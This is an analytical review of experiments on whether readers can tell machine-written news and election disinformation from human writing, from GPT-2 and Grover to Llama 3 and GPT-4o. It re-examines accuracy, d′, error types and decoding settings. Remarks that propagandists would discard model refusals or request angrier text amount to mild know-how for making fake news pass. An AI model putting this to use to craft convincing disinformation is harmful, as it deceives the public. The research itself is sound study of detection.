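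The 61% figure also suggests that readers were biased towards answering "human". They caught even the clumsiest GPT-3 article only 61% of the time, so their average hit rate for GPT-3 articles was probably below 50%. If so, they must have accepted more than half of the human articles to reach 52% accuracy overall. Brown and colleagues don't report hits and false alarms separately, so the size of this bias is unknown.

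They scored each reader by dividing the number of correct verdicts by the number of verdicts other than "I don't know", then averaged the scores over readers. "More likely" and "very likely" counted the same.

Leaving out undecided answers has little effect on the comparison, although it could overstate readers' accuracy on articles by the larger models, where they were undecided somewhat more often. Counting every undecided answer as an error would lower accuracy from 86% to about 83% for the control and from 52% to about 48% for GPT-3, widening the gap by one point. Carelessness doesn't explain the decline in accuracy, since people spent more time on articles by larger models.

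Brown and colleagues then tried longer articles, because earlier research had found that people detect machine text better when they see more of it. They chose 12 world news reports from Reuters, averaging 569 words, and GPT-3 wrote counterparts averaging 498 words. About 80 people judged these, and about 80 others judged long articles from the bad control. Accuracy was 88% for the control and again 52% for GPT-3.

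The identical 52% is only limited evidence that length doesn't help readers, because the interval runs from 48% to 57%, there were only 12 articles, and the outlet changed along with the length. Readers were also undecided more often, in 10.6% of their answers. The result still rules out a large benefit from the extra 300 words.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3 on local news

Brown and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one family. Clark and colleagues directly compared two generations, using GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2) and the full GPT-3. They recruited 780 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, all of whom had completed at least 1,000 tasks. Each worker read only one kind of text (stories, news or recipes), some written by people and some by one of the two models. The study collected 650 judgments for each combination of model and kind of text.

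The news came from 15 local newspapers. The researchers excluded articles that mentioned the coronavirus pandemic, used 50 of the rest as the human sample and took the headlines and first sentences of another 50 as prompts. Local stories were useful because the models were unlikely to have memorised them, and because a headline and first sentence tie the rest of the article to a definite subject.

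| Kind of text | Accuracy with GPT-2 | Accuracy with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

Across all three kinds of text, readers did better than chance against GPT-2 and no better than chance against GPT-3. The eight-point fall in accuracy has a margin of error of about three points if all the judgments are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy fell by six points on news, less than on stories, with a margin of about five and a half. The accuracy figures for news alone therefore barely distinguish the two generators, and an analysis that allowed for variation among articles might find no clear difference.

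The hit and false-alarm rates are more informative. Clark and colleagues don't list the false-alarm rates, but they can be estimated from either precision (the share of "machine" answers that were right) or the share of "human" answers. For GPT-2 news, the estimate is about 31% from precision and 32% from the share of "human" answers. For GPT-3 news, both methods give about 32%.

| News articles only | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
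|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47% | 37% |
| False-alarm rate (rebuilt) | about 32% | about 32% |
| Fooled rate | 53% | 63% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Bias (c) | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Readers were less accurate with GPT-3 than with GPT-2 entirely because they missed more machine-written articles. Both groups mistook real journalism for machine writing about equally often, but the GPT-3 readers took ten more of every hundred machine articles for human work. The GPT-3 row of the published table has a small inconsistency, but it doesn't change this result. If the reported accuracy of 51% is right and the recall figure is slightly off, the hit rate is about 35.5% and the false-alarm rate 33.5%, which puts d′ near 0.05 and makes the drop in hits eleven points instead of ten.

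Readers seem to have kept the same standard for calling an article human, and GPT-3's articles met it more often. The unchanged false-alarm rate means that their threshold stayed about 0.47 standard deviations above the average human article. The bias measure, c, still shifted as if readers had become more inclined to answer "human", because it locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the human and machine averages. When GPT-3's articles seem more human, their average moves towards the human one and the midpoint moves with it.

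Each of these hit rates is based on about 325 judgments of machine text. Even if the answers were independent, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of seven or eight points, so the true gap on news could be as small as three points or as large as 17 or 18.

Readers' confidence on news was almost the same for both models, with 51% of answers being "definitely" for GPT-2 and 52% for GPT-3. Readers also disagreed about which articles were suspicious, far more than one would expect if a few obvious blunders revealed which articles were machine-written. The reasons they gave, many of them about spelling and grammar, often contradicted each other.

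The two experiments roughly agree, although their weaker models differed in design and training data. Readers identified articles correctly 62% of the time with Brown and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model and 57% of the time with Clark and colleagues' GPT-2 XL. With the full GPT-3, accuracy fell to within two points of chance in both experiments. GPT-2 XL may have done better because Clark and colleagues' extracts were half the length of Brown and colleagues' Newser articles, but the readers and the human-written articles also differed.

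### Invented election news from GPT-2 to Llama 3

Both experiments used headlines from real stories, so neither was designed around fake news. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to what a propagandist would do. The team, based mainly at the Alan Turing Institute in London, compared 13 models, more than any of the other experiments. The models were released between February 2019 and April 2024.

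Each model wrote a four-part campaign: the first two sentences of a news article, the profile of a social media account, a post complaining about the news and a reply to the post. In two experiments, the false story was that a British MP had been accused of misusing campaign funds. The social media parts had a left-wing voice in one of these experiments and a right-wing voice in the other. In the third experiment, the false story was that the date of local elections had changed. Members of another research team wrote the human versions. The researchers replaced the MP's name and party with placeholders before anyone read the texts.

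Between March and June 2024, 780 people in the UK took part in each experiment, or 2,340 in all. Each participant saw material from only one model, with 60 participants per model in each experiment. For each part of the campaign, they read 15 items by the model and 15 by people, in random order, and marked each as human or AI. Each participant made 120 judgments in total.

Williams and colleagues use "humanness" to mean how often a model's text fooled readers into thinking a person wrote it. Meta's Llama 3 had the highest rate, at 62%, followed by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, at 59%. Nine of the 13 models fooled readers more than half of the time. The two oldest, GPT-2 and Google's T5, had the lowest rates.

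The researchers also fitted a regression that compares every model with GPT-2, adjusting for the readers' age, education and politics, the part of the campaign and how repetitive the items were. The results are odds ratios. If readers take a model's items for human 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2 means that a model's odds are twice GPT-2's.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Odds ratio, all experiments | Odds ratio, left-wing MP experiment |
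|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1 | 1 |
| T5 | Oct 2019 | 2.9 billion | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| GPT-Neo | Mar 2021 | 2.7 billion | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| Flan-T5 | Oct 2022 | 2.9 billion | 2.11 | 2.53 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Nov 2022 | undisclosed | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | undisclosed | 2.17 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | undisclosed | 2.22 | 2.51 |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | 13 billion | 1.32 | 3.22 |
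| Mistral | Sep 2023 | 7 billion | 2.47 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Dec 2023 | undisclosed | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Phi-2 | Dec 2023 | 2 billion | 2.49 | 2.71 |
| Gemma | Feb 2024 | 7 billion | 2.30 | 3.14 |
| Llama 3 | Apr 2024 | 70 billion | 3.49 | 3.97 |

These ratios also give an estimate of GPT-2's fooled rate. Llama 3's 62% is equivalent to odds of 1.63, and dividing by 3.49 gives odds of 0.47, or a fooled rate of about 32%. The same calculation from Gemini's 59% gives 31%. The estimate can only be roughly a third, because the regression adjusts for several other variables. The gap between GPT-2 and the best LLM is then around 30 percentage points, three times the gap Clark and colleagues found between GPT-2 and GPT-3 on news.

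Some of the extra gap comes from four more years of development, but much of it probably comes from how the researchers prompted the models. GPT-2 fooled 53% of Clark and colleagues' readers with articles that continued a real headline and first sentence after three examples, which is the kind of task it was built for. Williams and colleagues instead gave it an instruction that began with "Write". They used a version of GPT-2 trained further on instructions, but the older models still did poorly. When the team ran a larger set of similar requests, the five earliest models produced 83.5% of the responses that were incoherent or avoided the point. Readers in the study saw the prompt next to each text, which made it easy to spot a text that didn't do what the prompt asked.

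Flan-T5 is T5 with extra training on instructions and the same number of parameters, but its odds of passing as human were nearly six times as high as T5's. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that following a request can matter more than size. It also means that bad prose can't explain all the low scores of 2019.

The researchers also prompted the two generations slightly differently. They asked most of the newer models for 15 variations in a single request, which lets a model avoid repeating itself. GPT-2, T5, GPT-Neo and Flan-T5 couldn't do this, so the researchers gave them the same prompt 15 times. Readers saw all 15 items together, and in two of the three experiments they were more suspicious of items that resembled the others, a clue that someone reading a single article wouldn't have.

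Refusals distort the results in the opposite direction. Llama 2 and Gemma sometimes refused to write what the researchers asked for, and readers saw these obviously machine-written refusals among the other items. Neither model refused in the left-wing MP experiment, where Llama 2's odds ratio rises from 1.32 to 3.22. A propagandist would discard refusals, so the last column is the better guide to what the public might see from these two models.

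LLMs did well on news. Llama 2, which didn't refuse the news prompts, fooled readers 61% of the time in the news part of the campaign, more than any other model, and GPT-3.5 also beat Llama 3 and Gemini. The news part also had the most cases in which readers took a model's items for human more often than they did the human-written ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that news is easier to imitate than social media because it has a fixed, polished style. But the items were only two sentences long, and the human ones were written by researchers rather than journalists. Items by a good reporter might have been harder to beat.

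The false-alarm rate followed a different pattern from the one in Clark and colleagues' experiment. The more often a model's items passed as human, the more often readers rejected the human items beside them, with a correlation of −0.92 between the two acceptance rates. The researchers attribute part of this to the design. Readers who expect about half the items to be machine-written will try to use the two labels equally often, so accepting a machine item as human tends to make them reject a human one. If readers split the labels exactly in half, a fooled rate of 62% would mean that they accepted only 38% of the human items. The actual gap was probably smaller, but on average readers did rate Llama 3's and Gemini's texts as human more often than the human-written ones.

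A fooled rate above 50% means something different in the Llama 3 test than in one where readers lean towards answering "human". Clark and colleagues' readers judged 53% of GPT-2's news to be human-written, yet could still tell it from journalism slightly better than chance. Readers in the Llama 3 test judged 62% of the model's items to be human-written but a smaller share of the items people wrote, so they were using the wrong clues.

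Participants did better in the election date experiment. They all lived in London, and the story concerned their own area. Neither Llama 3 nor Gemini outdid the human authors, and the average fooled rate across models was 44%, compared with 53% and 48% in the two MP experiments. Local detail seems to have been harder to fake, which could be because the readers knew London or because the models lacked local information.

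### Differences among the newer LLMs

In Williams and colleagues' data, most of the rise in the fooled rate happens between GPT-2 and the first models trained to follow instructions. After that, newer models don't consistently score higher. If GPT-2's fooled rate is again taken to be about a third, the odds ratios imply roughly 50% for Flan-T5 and 57% for the older GPT-3.5, both released in late 2022. GPT-4, released a few months later, is near 51%, which is also lower than Phi-2, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Gemini have the highest rates and are among the newest models in the table, which fits an upward trend, but Gemma is newer than Gemini and scores lower even where it refused nothing.

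General ability may be only one influence on how human a text seems, which would explain why the trend is upward but has exceptions. The extra training that makes a model helpful also tends to give it a recognisable style, and Williams and colleagues suggest that this may make newer models too uniform. Their measurements don't support this overall, as newer models wrote somewhat more varied items, though GPT-4 was more repetitive than Flan-T5 in the MP experiments.

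Loth and colleagues mainly compared LLMs with one another. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral write news fragments on real topics, prompted each model to adopt a persona, and checked the fragments for factual consistency so that invented facts wouldn't reveal that a machine wrote them. Readers rated the fragments on a slider from machine to human, and all six models' average scores fell between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is the middle. A test for differences among the six gave a p-value of 0.09, and the researchers concluded that readers fail equally at detecting all of them.

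A p-value of 0.09 is weak support for the word "equally". The averages are also hard to reconcile with the test result. If the six models had similar numbers of judgments, as the paper's description of a balanced design implies, and their averages really spanned 0.44 to 0.55, readers would have had to push the slider close to one end or the other nearly every time to produce that result. More likely, some models had far fewer judgments than others, in which case the test provides little information about those models.

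The test among models also implies 2,355 judgments of machine text, more than the 2,318 judgments in the whole study. The comparison with human text has a similar problem, and only about 2% of its fragments were human-written. The researchers report a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which fits two groups of equal size. With a 98-to-2 split, the same test result implies about 0.13. The difference may still be zero, but these data can't rule out one comparable to the d′ of 0.39 that Clark and colleagues' readers achieved against GPT-2.

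No large model stood out from the small ones. Mistral and Gemma, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-4o, and Williams and colleagues also found Mistral level with GPT-4 or slightly ahead. Anyone can run models of that size on a good home computer. Brown and colleagues needed 175 billion parameters in 2020 to bring readers' accuracy down to chance, so newer training methods have made this possible with far smaller models, even where they haven't made the text more convincing.

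Long sessions make the results of both experiments harder to interpret. Loth and colleagues found that judgments got worse after about 30 fragments, and Williams and colleagues asked each person for 120 judgments. Tiredness may explain some of the failure to spot LLM text, although readers in the election experiments were equally tired when judging each model's text.

### Political posts in 2026

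On 23 November 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an experiment on social media posts about the 2024 US presidential debate. The researchers are from Georgetown University, according to Europa Press' *Los usuarios apenas distinguen las publicaciones políticas creadas por IA* (2026). SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) reports that 1,122 people compared real posts with AI-generated ones and picked out the AI post in 58.6% of comparisons. They did best with TikTok posts and worst with posts from X, and they tended to take negative posts for human and positive ones for AI.

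News outlets described the 58.6% figure in two ways. SMC España's headline says that people can barely tell the posts apart, while Agencia SINC's *¿Los ciudadanos distinguen el contenido político generado con IA en redes sociales?* says that many people do identify AI content, if only modestly. Both descriptions fit the figure, but neither accounts for the test format. If each comparison set one AI post against one human post, readers had an easier task than judging posts singly. In that case, their sensitivity (d′) was √2 × 0.217, or 0.31, and unbiased readers with that sensitivity would judge about 56% of single posts correctly.

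Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told SMC España that the study assumes the real posts came from people. The researchers screened accounts with Botometer, a tool for spotting automated accounts that he considers very unreliable, and a human user could still have had AI write the post. The objection is a good one, but it would take a lot of AI-written posts to change the result much. If a tenth of the supposedly human posts were AI-written and readers could only guess in those comparisons, their success rate in the rest would have been just under 60%. If a fifth were AI-written, it would have been about 61%.

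Readers in this experiment did about as well as Clark and colleagues' readers who judged GPT-2 news, and a little better than those who judged GPT-3 news. Zhao and colleagues' participants, who judged answers about short stories, had a d′ of about 0.54 against GPT-5 once the format is taken into account. These figures don't show that text from newer models is steadily harder to recognise, but they can't rule it out either. Short posts, literary answers and local news are different kinds of writing, and readers in 2026 have seen far more AI text than readers in 2021 had.

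Settling this would require testing old and new generators in the same experiment. Williams and colleagues come closest, but their newest model, Llama 3, was more than two and a half years old by December 2026. Loth and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-4o but left out the earlier generators. None of the four experiments that name their models tested Grover, even though its designers built it specifically to write news.

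## Grammar, commonsense and other errors that give a machine away

Readers mistook GPT-3's news for human writing more often than GPT-2's. This may be because GPT-3 made fewer mistakes, such as garbled sentences or descriptions of fires burning under water. Testing that explanation requires knowing which mistakes each generator made and whether readers noticed them. Most of the evidence dates from the years when researchers mainly studied GPT-2 and GPT-3. Research on newer LLMs has mostly compared writing styles.

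### Marking errors word by word

In error annotation, readers highlight each faulty passage in a text and say what is wrong with it. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) introduced a scheme for this, called Scarecrow, in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* They gave GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Grover and GPT-3 the opening sentences of news articles from January 2020 and had each model write the next paragraph, of 80 to 145 tokens. The journalists' own next paragraphs served as the human sample. January 2020 suited the test because it fell after GPT-3's training data ended in 2019 and before the pandemic took over the news.

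To qualify, online workers took a paid training course and scored at least 90 out of 100 on its test. Ten of them then read each paragraph without knowing who or what had written it. For each problem they found, they highlighted the smallest span of text that contained it, chose one of ten categories, rated its severity and explained what was wrong. In all, they marked 41,862 spans in 1,308 paragraphs. The examples below are the researchers' own, slightly shortened.

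| Category | What readers mark | Example | Trend up to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words | "Emoticons" in cats, instead of emotions | Levels off |
| Off-prompt | Text that ignores or contradicts the opening sentence | After an opening about record growth in China, the economy shrinks by 10% | Levels off |
| Redundant | Repeated words or ideas | People declutter a space and also get rid of the clutter | Doesn't fall |
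| Self-contradiction | Text that contradicts itself | A plan to replace cardboard packaging becomes a plan to use fewer plastic bags | Doesn't fall |
| Incoherent | Text that is confusing for some other reason | A husband draws a map of cheese toast on the toast | Falls |
| Bad maths | Wrong sums or conversions | £1,000 equals $18,868 | Levels off |
| Encyclopedic | Facts the reader knows to be wrong | Justin Trudeau is prime minister of Japan | Falls |
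| Commonsense | Conflicts with everyday knowledge | A spa stitches dresses | Falls |
| Needs Google | Claims the reader would have to look up | A named man runs an obscure health foundation | Highest in human news |
| Technical jargon | Words that need expertise | "Photovoltaic" | Highest in human news |

Dou and colleagues call the last two categories "reader issues", because the text may be correct. They told the workers not to look anything up, so an invented official at an invented foundation counts as "needs Google", even though in fake news that invention might be the central lie. The scheme records errors that a reader can spot from the text alone, which excludes competent lies.

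Commonsense errors can be subtle. In a GPT-3 paragraph about a rumoured Apple car, Apple develops a Lincoln Navigator and hires Burberry's head of product design to lead the integration of software and hardware. Both claims are grammatical, but to spot the errors a reader has to know that the Navigator is another company's car and that a fashion designer is an odd choice for the job.

### Which errors became rarer

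Dou and colleagues measured each error category by the share of the text that annotators marked with it. Commonsense, encyclopedic and incoherent passages became rarer as models grew. They were also rarer in text from Grover than in text from GPT-2 XL, a model of the same size and architecture, so training on news helped too. Grammar errors, bad maths and off-prompt passages did not decline further with GPT-3.

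GPT-2 tended to repeat words, as in dogs that are "starting to start", while GPT-3 got stuck on a subject and rephrased the same idea several times. GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as the earlier models, but each repetition ran longer. GPT-2 Small rarely contradicted itself because its text made so little sense that it seldom stated anything clearly enough to contradict.

The result for grammar depends on how errors are counted. When the researchers counted each marked error once, regardless of its length, grammar errors declined more clearly with model size. They also left out the mildest grammar errors because workers disagreed too much about them. GPT-3's grammar was therefore probably somewhat better than GPT-2's, but this improvement is less certain than the one in common sense.

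The published totals also allow a cruder comparison, the average number of marks a worker made in one paragraph.

| Who wrote the paragraph | Marks per reading |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.8 |
| Grover | 3.8 |
| GPT-3 | 3.0 |
| People | 2.9 |

GPT-3 does almost as well as people on this count. But the count includes reader issues, which are most common in news written by people, so the gap in actual errors is wider.

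Few of the marks workers made on GPT-3's text concerned common sense. In a typical set of 500 readings, they marked about 39 commonsense errors, compared with about 126 grammar errors, 167 off-prompt passages and 483 claims that readers would need Google to check. They marked only about nine maths errors, though these did not become less common with larger models.

### Errors that readers see in human news

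Even trained workers missed most of what their colleagues found. On average, a worker marked only 2% of the words that any of the other nine labelled as commonsense errors, and 4% for grammar errors. The figures were much higher for off-prompt passages (31%) and repetition (35%). An untrained reader of a single article would presumably catch even less.

Low agreement could also mean that many of the marks were mistaken. The workers made nearly three marks per reading on real journalism, and the error they marked most often there was "off-prompt", which should be rare when journalists are continuing their own sentences. Some marks were on leftovers from web pages, such as links and advertisements in the middle of an article, and others were on text with nothing wrong in it.

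To estimate how much this matters, Dou and colleagues compared human news with GPT-3's output at the setting that drew the fewest error marks, where the two appeared to contain equally many errors. One researcher then reread ten marks from each of the eight error categories for each source. After excluding the web leftovers and weighting the categories by how common they were, the team estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9% of those on human text. If the two had equal numbers of marks, GPT-3's text contained about five times as many genuine errors.

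The factor of five is rough because it rests on one person's judgment of 160 marks. Still, it suggests how readers can fail to identify the source even when the texts differ. A reader who counts apparent errors will find about as many in a journalist's article as in one by GPT-3, although most of those in the journalist's article are not real errors.

### Finding the sentence where the machine takes over

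Scarecrow's workers looked for errors but never had to say who wrote the text. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) connected the two tasks with an online game called RoFT. Each round starts with a human-written sentence from a news article, story, recipe or presidential speech, then reveals up to nine more sentences, one at a time. About a tenth of the passages are entirely human-written. In the rest, a language model takes over at a random point and writes the remaining sentences.

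After each sentence, the player decides whether a person or a machine wrote it. The round ends when the player answers "machine". Picking the first machine-written sentence earns five points, the next one four, and so on down to zero, while answering "machine" too early earns nothing. The players were students taking an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. Some found that they could earn points by always giving the same answer, so the researchers removed long runs of identical answers. They also evened out the lengths of the human openings, which left 21,646 annotations.

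Players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When a passage contained machine text, they stopped somewhere inside it 72.3% of the time. Their average score was 2.08 points, against 1.31 for random guessing.

When players answered "machine", they also chose a reason from a list or wrote their own. For text generated by GPT-2 XL, commonsense errors made up 26% of the reasons for recipes but only 10% for news. Dugan and colleagues point out that a recipe starts with a list of ingredients, so a step that adds cream is suspicious if cream isn't listed. Recipes also rely on unstated knowledge, such as having to crack eggs before whisking them. Readers have far less to check a news article against, especially if they know nothing about the event.

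Players averaged between 2.5 and 2.6 points when they based their guess on a commonsense error, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction of the previous text. When they cited grammar, they averaged 1.78, the lowest of any reason. Citing "generic" language also went with poor guesses, yet players gave that reason more often for news than for the other genres, and relied less on the kinds of error that went with higher scores.

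Dankova's *You Had Better Check the Facts* reports a similar ranking for medical news. She fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 2,000 articles from *Medical News Today*. In an online quiz, 134 people judged excerpts of seven to ten sentences and ticked the errors that had guided their decisions. They recognised 78% of the machine-written excerpts and 77% of the human-written ones, for a d′ of about 1.5. This small model was much easier to detect than GPT-2 XL was in Clark and colleagues' news test, where d′ was 0.39.

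Among native English speakers, ticking "internal contradiction" multiplied the odds of recognising a machine text by about 44, compared with 27 for factual nonsense, 15 for repetition, 8 for grammar and 5 for formatting. These ratios overstate how much each error helped. People who had already answered "machine" had a reason to tick some error, and people who had answered "human" had little reason to tick any, so every kind of error appears to help. The order of the ratios is more informative than their sizes, and contradictions and false facts rank well above grammar, as in RoFT.

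### What readers say they look at

Many readers concentrate on a text's form, which is the least helpful clue to whether a machine wrote it. Clark and colleagues coded 150 explanations from people who had judged texts by GPT-3 and by human writers. Of the labels they assigned, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, style and tone, 25% concerned content, and 28% concerned what machines can or can't do. Spelling, grammar or punctuation came up in 45 of the 150 explanations. The sample covers stories and recipes as well as news, so the proportions for news alone may differ.

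Readers also used the same features to reach opposite verdicts. They cited spelling and grammar errors, formality and clarity as reasons for answering both "human" and "machine". Two readers answered "human" for opposite reasons. One pointed to a missing Oxford comma because "a computer would know better", while the other thought no bot could have produced a text with proper grammar and punctuation.

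One reader argued that an article containing a quotation had to be written by a person, since AI can't interview people. Another wondered how a bot could create quotes. These comments are especially worrying for fake news because a language model can easily invent quotations. Readers ought to check the quotations, but these readers became more confident that a person had written the article because of them.

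### Fewer errors, blander text

The errors in a machine-written text depend on the decoding rule as well as the model. Besides the default setting, Dou and colleagues tested GPT-3 with several values of p and temperature. They also tested it with and without a frequency penalty, which discourages repetition by lowering a token's score each time it appears.

Without the penalty, more randomness produced more off-prompt passages but less repetition. At the least random setting, where the model always picks the most likely token, GPT-3 repeated itself so much that its text had more errors than GPT-2 XL's at the default setting. With the penalty, the same setting produced the text with the fewest apparent errors, which seemed to match human news. Changing the settings thus made more difference than the hundredfold increase in size from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3.

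Always choosing likely words has a drawback that people rarely notice. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2020) used GPT-2 Large to produce general web text with three decoding rules. University students judged excerpts of up to 192 tokens after working through ten examples. The researchers also trained a separate detector for each rule, based on Google's language model BERT.

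| Decoding rule | Students' accuracy | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 71% | 79% |

Top-k sampling fooled the students most and the detector least. Its text has fewer mistakes for people to notice, but it uses common words too often. At the start of a text, it placed about 80% of the probability on the 500 most common tokens, whereas in human writing it takes at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. A detector trained on hundreds of thousands of texts can pick up this excess, but a reader can't see it in a few paragraphs.

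The students' figures are less certain than the detector's because they rest on only about 75 to 87 judgments of machine text for each rule. The six-point difference between nucleus sampling and sampling from all tokens could easily be due to chance. The detector's success on bland text, however, depends on training with text from the same decoding rule. After training on top-k text, it was right only 57% of the time on nucleus text and 44% on text sampled from all tokens.

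RoFT shows the same pattern for people reading news by GPT-2 XL. Players averaged 2.20 points when the model sampled from all tokens, 1.79 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.4, and 1.68 when it always chose the most likely token. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. All three settings penalized repetition, so the least random text didn't get stuck in loops.

Some of the apparent advantage of later models may come from better decoding. Zellers and colleagues generated Grover's articles with p = 0.96, and Dou and colleagues used the same value for their main comparison of models. Ippolito and colleagues concluded that much lower values might be necessary to make text noticeably more convincing to people, so GPT-2 and Grover could probably have fooled more readers at a lower p.

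### What LLM text has instead of errors

By 2024, LLMs could produce false news with few faults of logic or language. *MegaFake* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used two models, GLM and Llama, to generate a large collection of true and false articles. Ordinary readers rated 96% of a random sample of 1,708 articles as fluent. Screening for unintended LLM errors found logical faults in about 1% of the articles it covered and factual inconsistencies in about 11%. Factual errors are hard to spot without looking something up. The screening left out two of the four kinds of fake news, including articles written from a short message, where the models had to invent the most.

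LLM text still differs from human text in style. Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026), in *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, collected true and false news in Portuguese and had GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 write counterparts. They counted words from standard lists, such as words that express anger. The table gives the differences for false news relative to human-written fakes.

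| Kind of word | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −64% | −54% | −64% |
| Positive emotion | +70% | +77% | +79% |
| Anger | −33% | −51% | −40% |
| Anxiety | −46% | −44% | −39% |
| Cause and effect | +42% | +38% | +54% |

The LLMs' fakes are more formal than the human fakes, but they also contain more emotional words because they use more positive ones. Rodrigues and colleagues suspect that safety training steers the models away from upsetting material, while people who write fake news use negative emotion to provoke readers. The LLMs' articles are also longer on average and more uniform in length, with a less varied vocabulary.

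Comparing LLM text with human-written fake news may exaggerate some of these differences, because the human fakes are sloppy. But the LLMs' true news also used informal words less often than journalists' articles did, so the hoaxers' carelessness doesn't fully explain the LLMs' formality. The researchers found similar tendencies in English.

The evidence that LLM news has longer sentences is weaker. Wang and colleagues report average sentence lengths of about 23 to 29 words for the different kinds of fake news in their collection, but they give no figure for human articles. Rodrigues and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people vary their sentence length more than LLMs do. LLM sentences may therefore be better described as more uniform in length than as longer.

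The evidence on vocabulary is even less clear. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) compares about 600 paragraphs from American opinion articles and reports that those labelled AI-written score higher on Brunet's index, a measure of vocabulary. The paper interprets this as a richer vocabulary, although a higher score usually means a poorer one. A more basic problem is that nobody knows who wrote the paragraphs. The study used an automatic detector to label them and kept those with the highest confidence scores, so the differences partly reflect the style that the detector classifies as AI.

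Stock phrasing is perhaps the most familiar complaint about LLMs, and people often call the result "slop". *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) describes a scheme for annotating it in which readers highlight and label passages, much as in Scarecrow. In a pilot, five professional copy-editors marked ten news articles and ten answers to questions. They disagreed mostly about labels and how to apply them, and less about which passages were at fault, which suggests that skilled readers can locate weak passages even when they describe the weakness differently. The pilot tested the scheme, and its 20 texts are too few to show how common slop is in LLM news.

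The public may already use one of these differences. In the experiment on social media posts about the 2024 US presidential debate, readers tended to judge negative posts to be human-written and positive ones to be AI-written. This is a useful cue if English political posts resemble Portuguese news in this respect, but a propagandist can easily defeat it by asking the model for an angrier article.

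### Do fewer errors cause more deception?

A clean test of this claim would add or remove one kind of error in an article, change nothing else and compare readers' judgments. Part of RoFT comes close to this. In 100 rounds, the news passage switched to a different, randomly selected news article instead of machine text. Journalists had written every sentence, so the writing was sound and players could notice the switch only from the break in the story. They averaged 2.75 points on these rounds, compared with 1.79 on news generated by GPT-2 XL at the usual setting.

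This is good experimental evidence that a loss of coherence alone makes readers suspicious. However, the break is cruder than most that a generator would produce, and the test covers no other kind of error. The score is also surprisingly low out of a possible five, given that the researchers had expected these rounds to be trivial.

The decoding results are experimental too, since the researchers changed the setting and kept the model the same. They show that decoding affects how often people detect machine text, and errors are the most likely reason. But a lower p also makes the text more predictable and less varied, and readers may respond to that. Neither Dugan and colleagues nor Ippolito and colleagues counted the errors at each setting, while Dou and colleagues counted errors but didn't ask readers who wrote the text. The link between errors and detection therefore has to be inferred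 from studies with different texts and readers.

The same limitation applies more strongly to comparisons of model size, because a larger model differs in so many ways. In RoFT, players earned 2.26 points on stories by GPT-2 Small and 1.65 on those by GPT-2 XL. A second round found no significant difference between GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL. At the usual setting, players scored 1.68 on GPT-3's news and 1.76 on GPT-2 XL's, and GPT-3's recipes were, if anything, easier to detect. Dugan and colleagues attribute this to the game, which shows one sentence at a time, giving players little context. They think the game would need far more data to separate the best models.

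The reasons that players and quiz-takers gave are only correlational evidence of which errors give a machine away. Good readers may be more likely to notice contradictions but also to judge correctly for other reasons, such as reading slowly. A text that is obviously machine-written may also contain several faults when the reader reports only one.

Grammar seems to be a small part of the explanation. It improved less clearly than common sense between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and readers who relied on it did worst in RoFT. Commonsense errors are a better candidate, but they were too rare in news to easily explain the whole difference. Clark and colleagues' readers missed ten more of every hundred articles by GPT-3 than by GPT-2. Scarecrow's workers marked a commonsense error in GPT-3's text in about eight of every hundred readings. For these errors alone to account for the difference, the rate for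 GPT-2 would have to be more than twice as high, and every additional error would have to change a reader's verdict. Incoherence also became rarer and probably contributed.

Staying on the subject seems to matter a great deal with models that follow instructions. It is the most likely reason Flan-T5 passed for human so much more often than T5 in Williams and colleagues' experiment. A text that ignored the prompt in that experiment would have counted as off-prompt in Scarecrow.

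All these experiments concern source detection. A commonsense error might also make a false story harder to believe, but the RoFT players and Dankova's readers only had to say who wrote the text, so their answers don't show whether it does.

Clark and colleagues' results also suggest that paying attention to content isn't enough to identify machine text when errors are scarce. Among readers who first saw worked examples, the share of comments about content doubled to 50%, but accuracy on GPT-3's news was 53%, compared with 51% without the examples.

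## Credibility ratings of news by Grover and GPT-2

Readers can notice the errors that give away a machine-written article and still find it credible. In an article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Kreps and colleagues reported that readers of GPT-2's stories picked out dubious grammar and facts, yet concluded that the stories were authentic and believable. Grover outscored the human-written originals on one kind of article as early as 2019.

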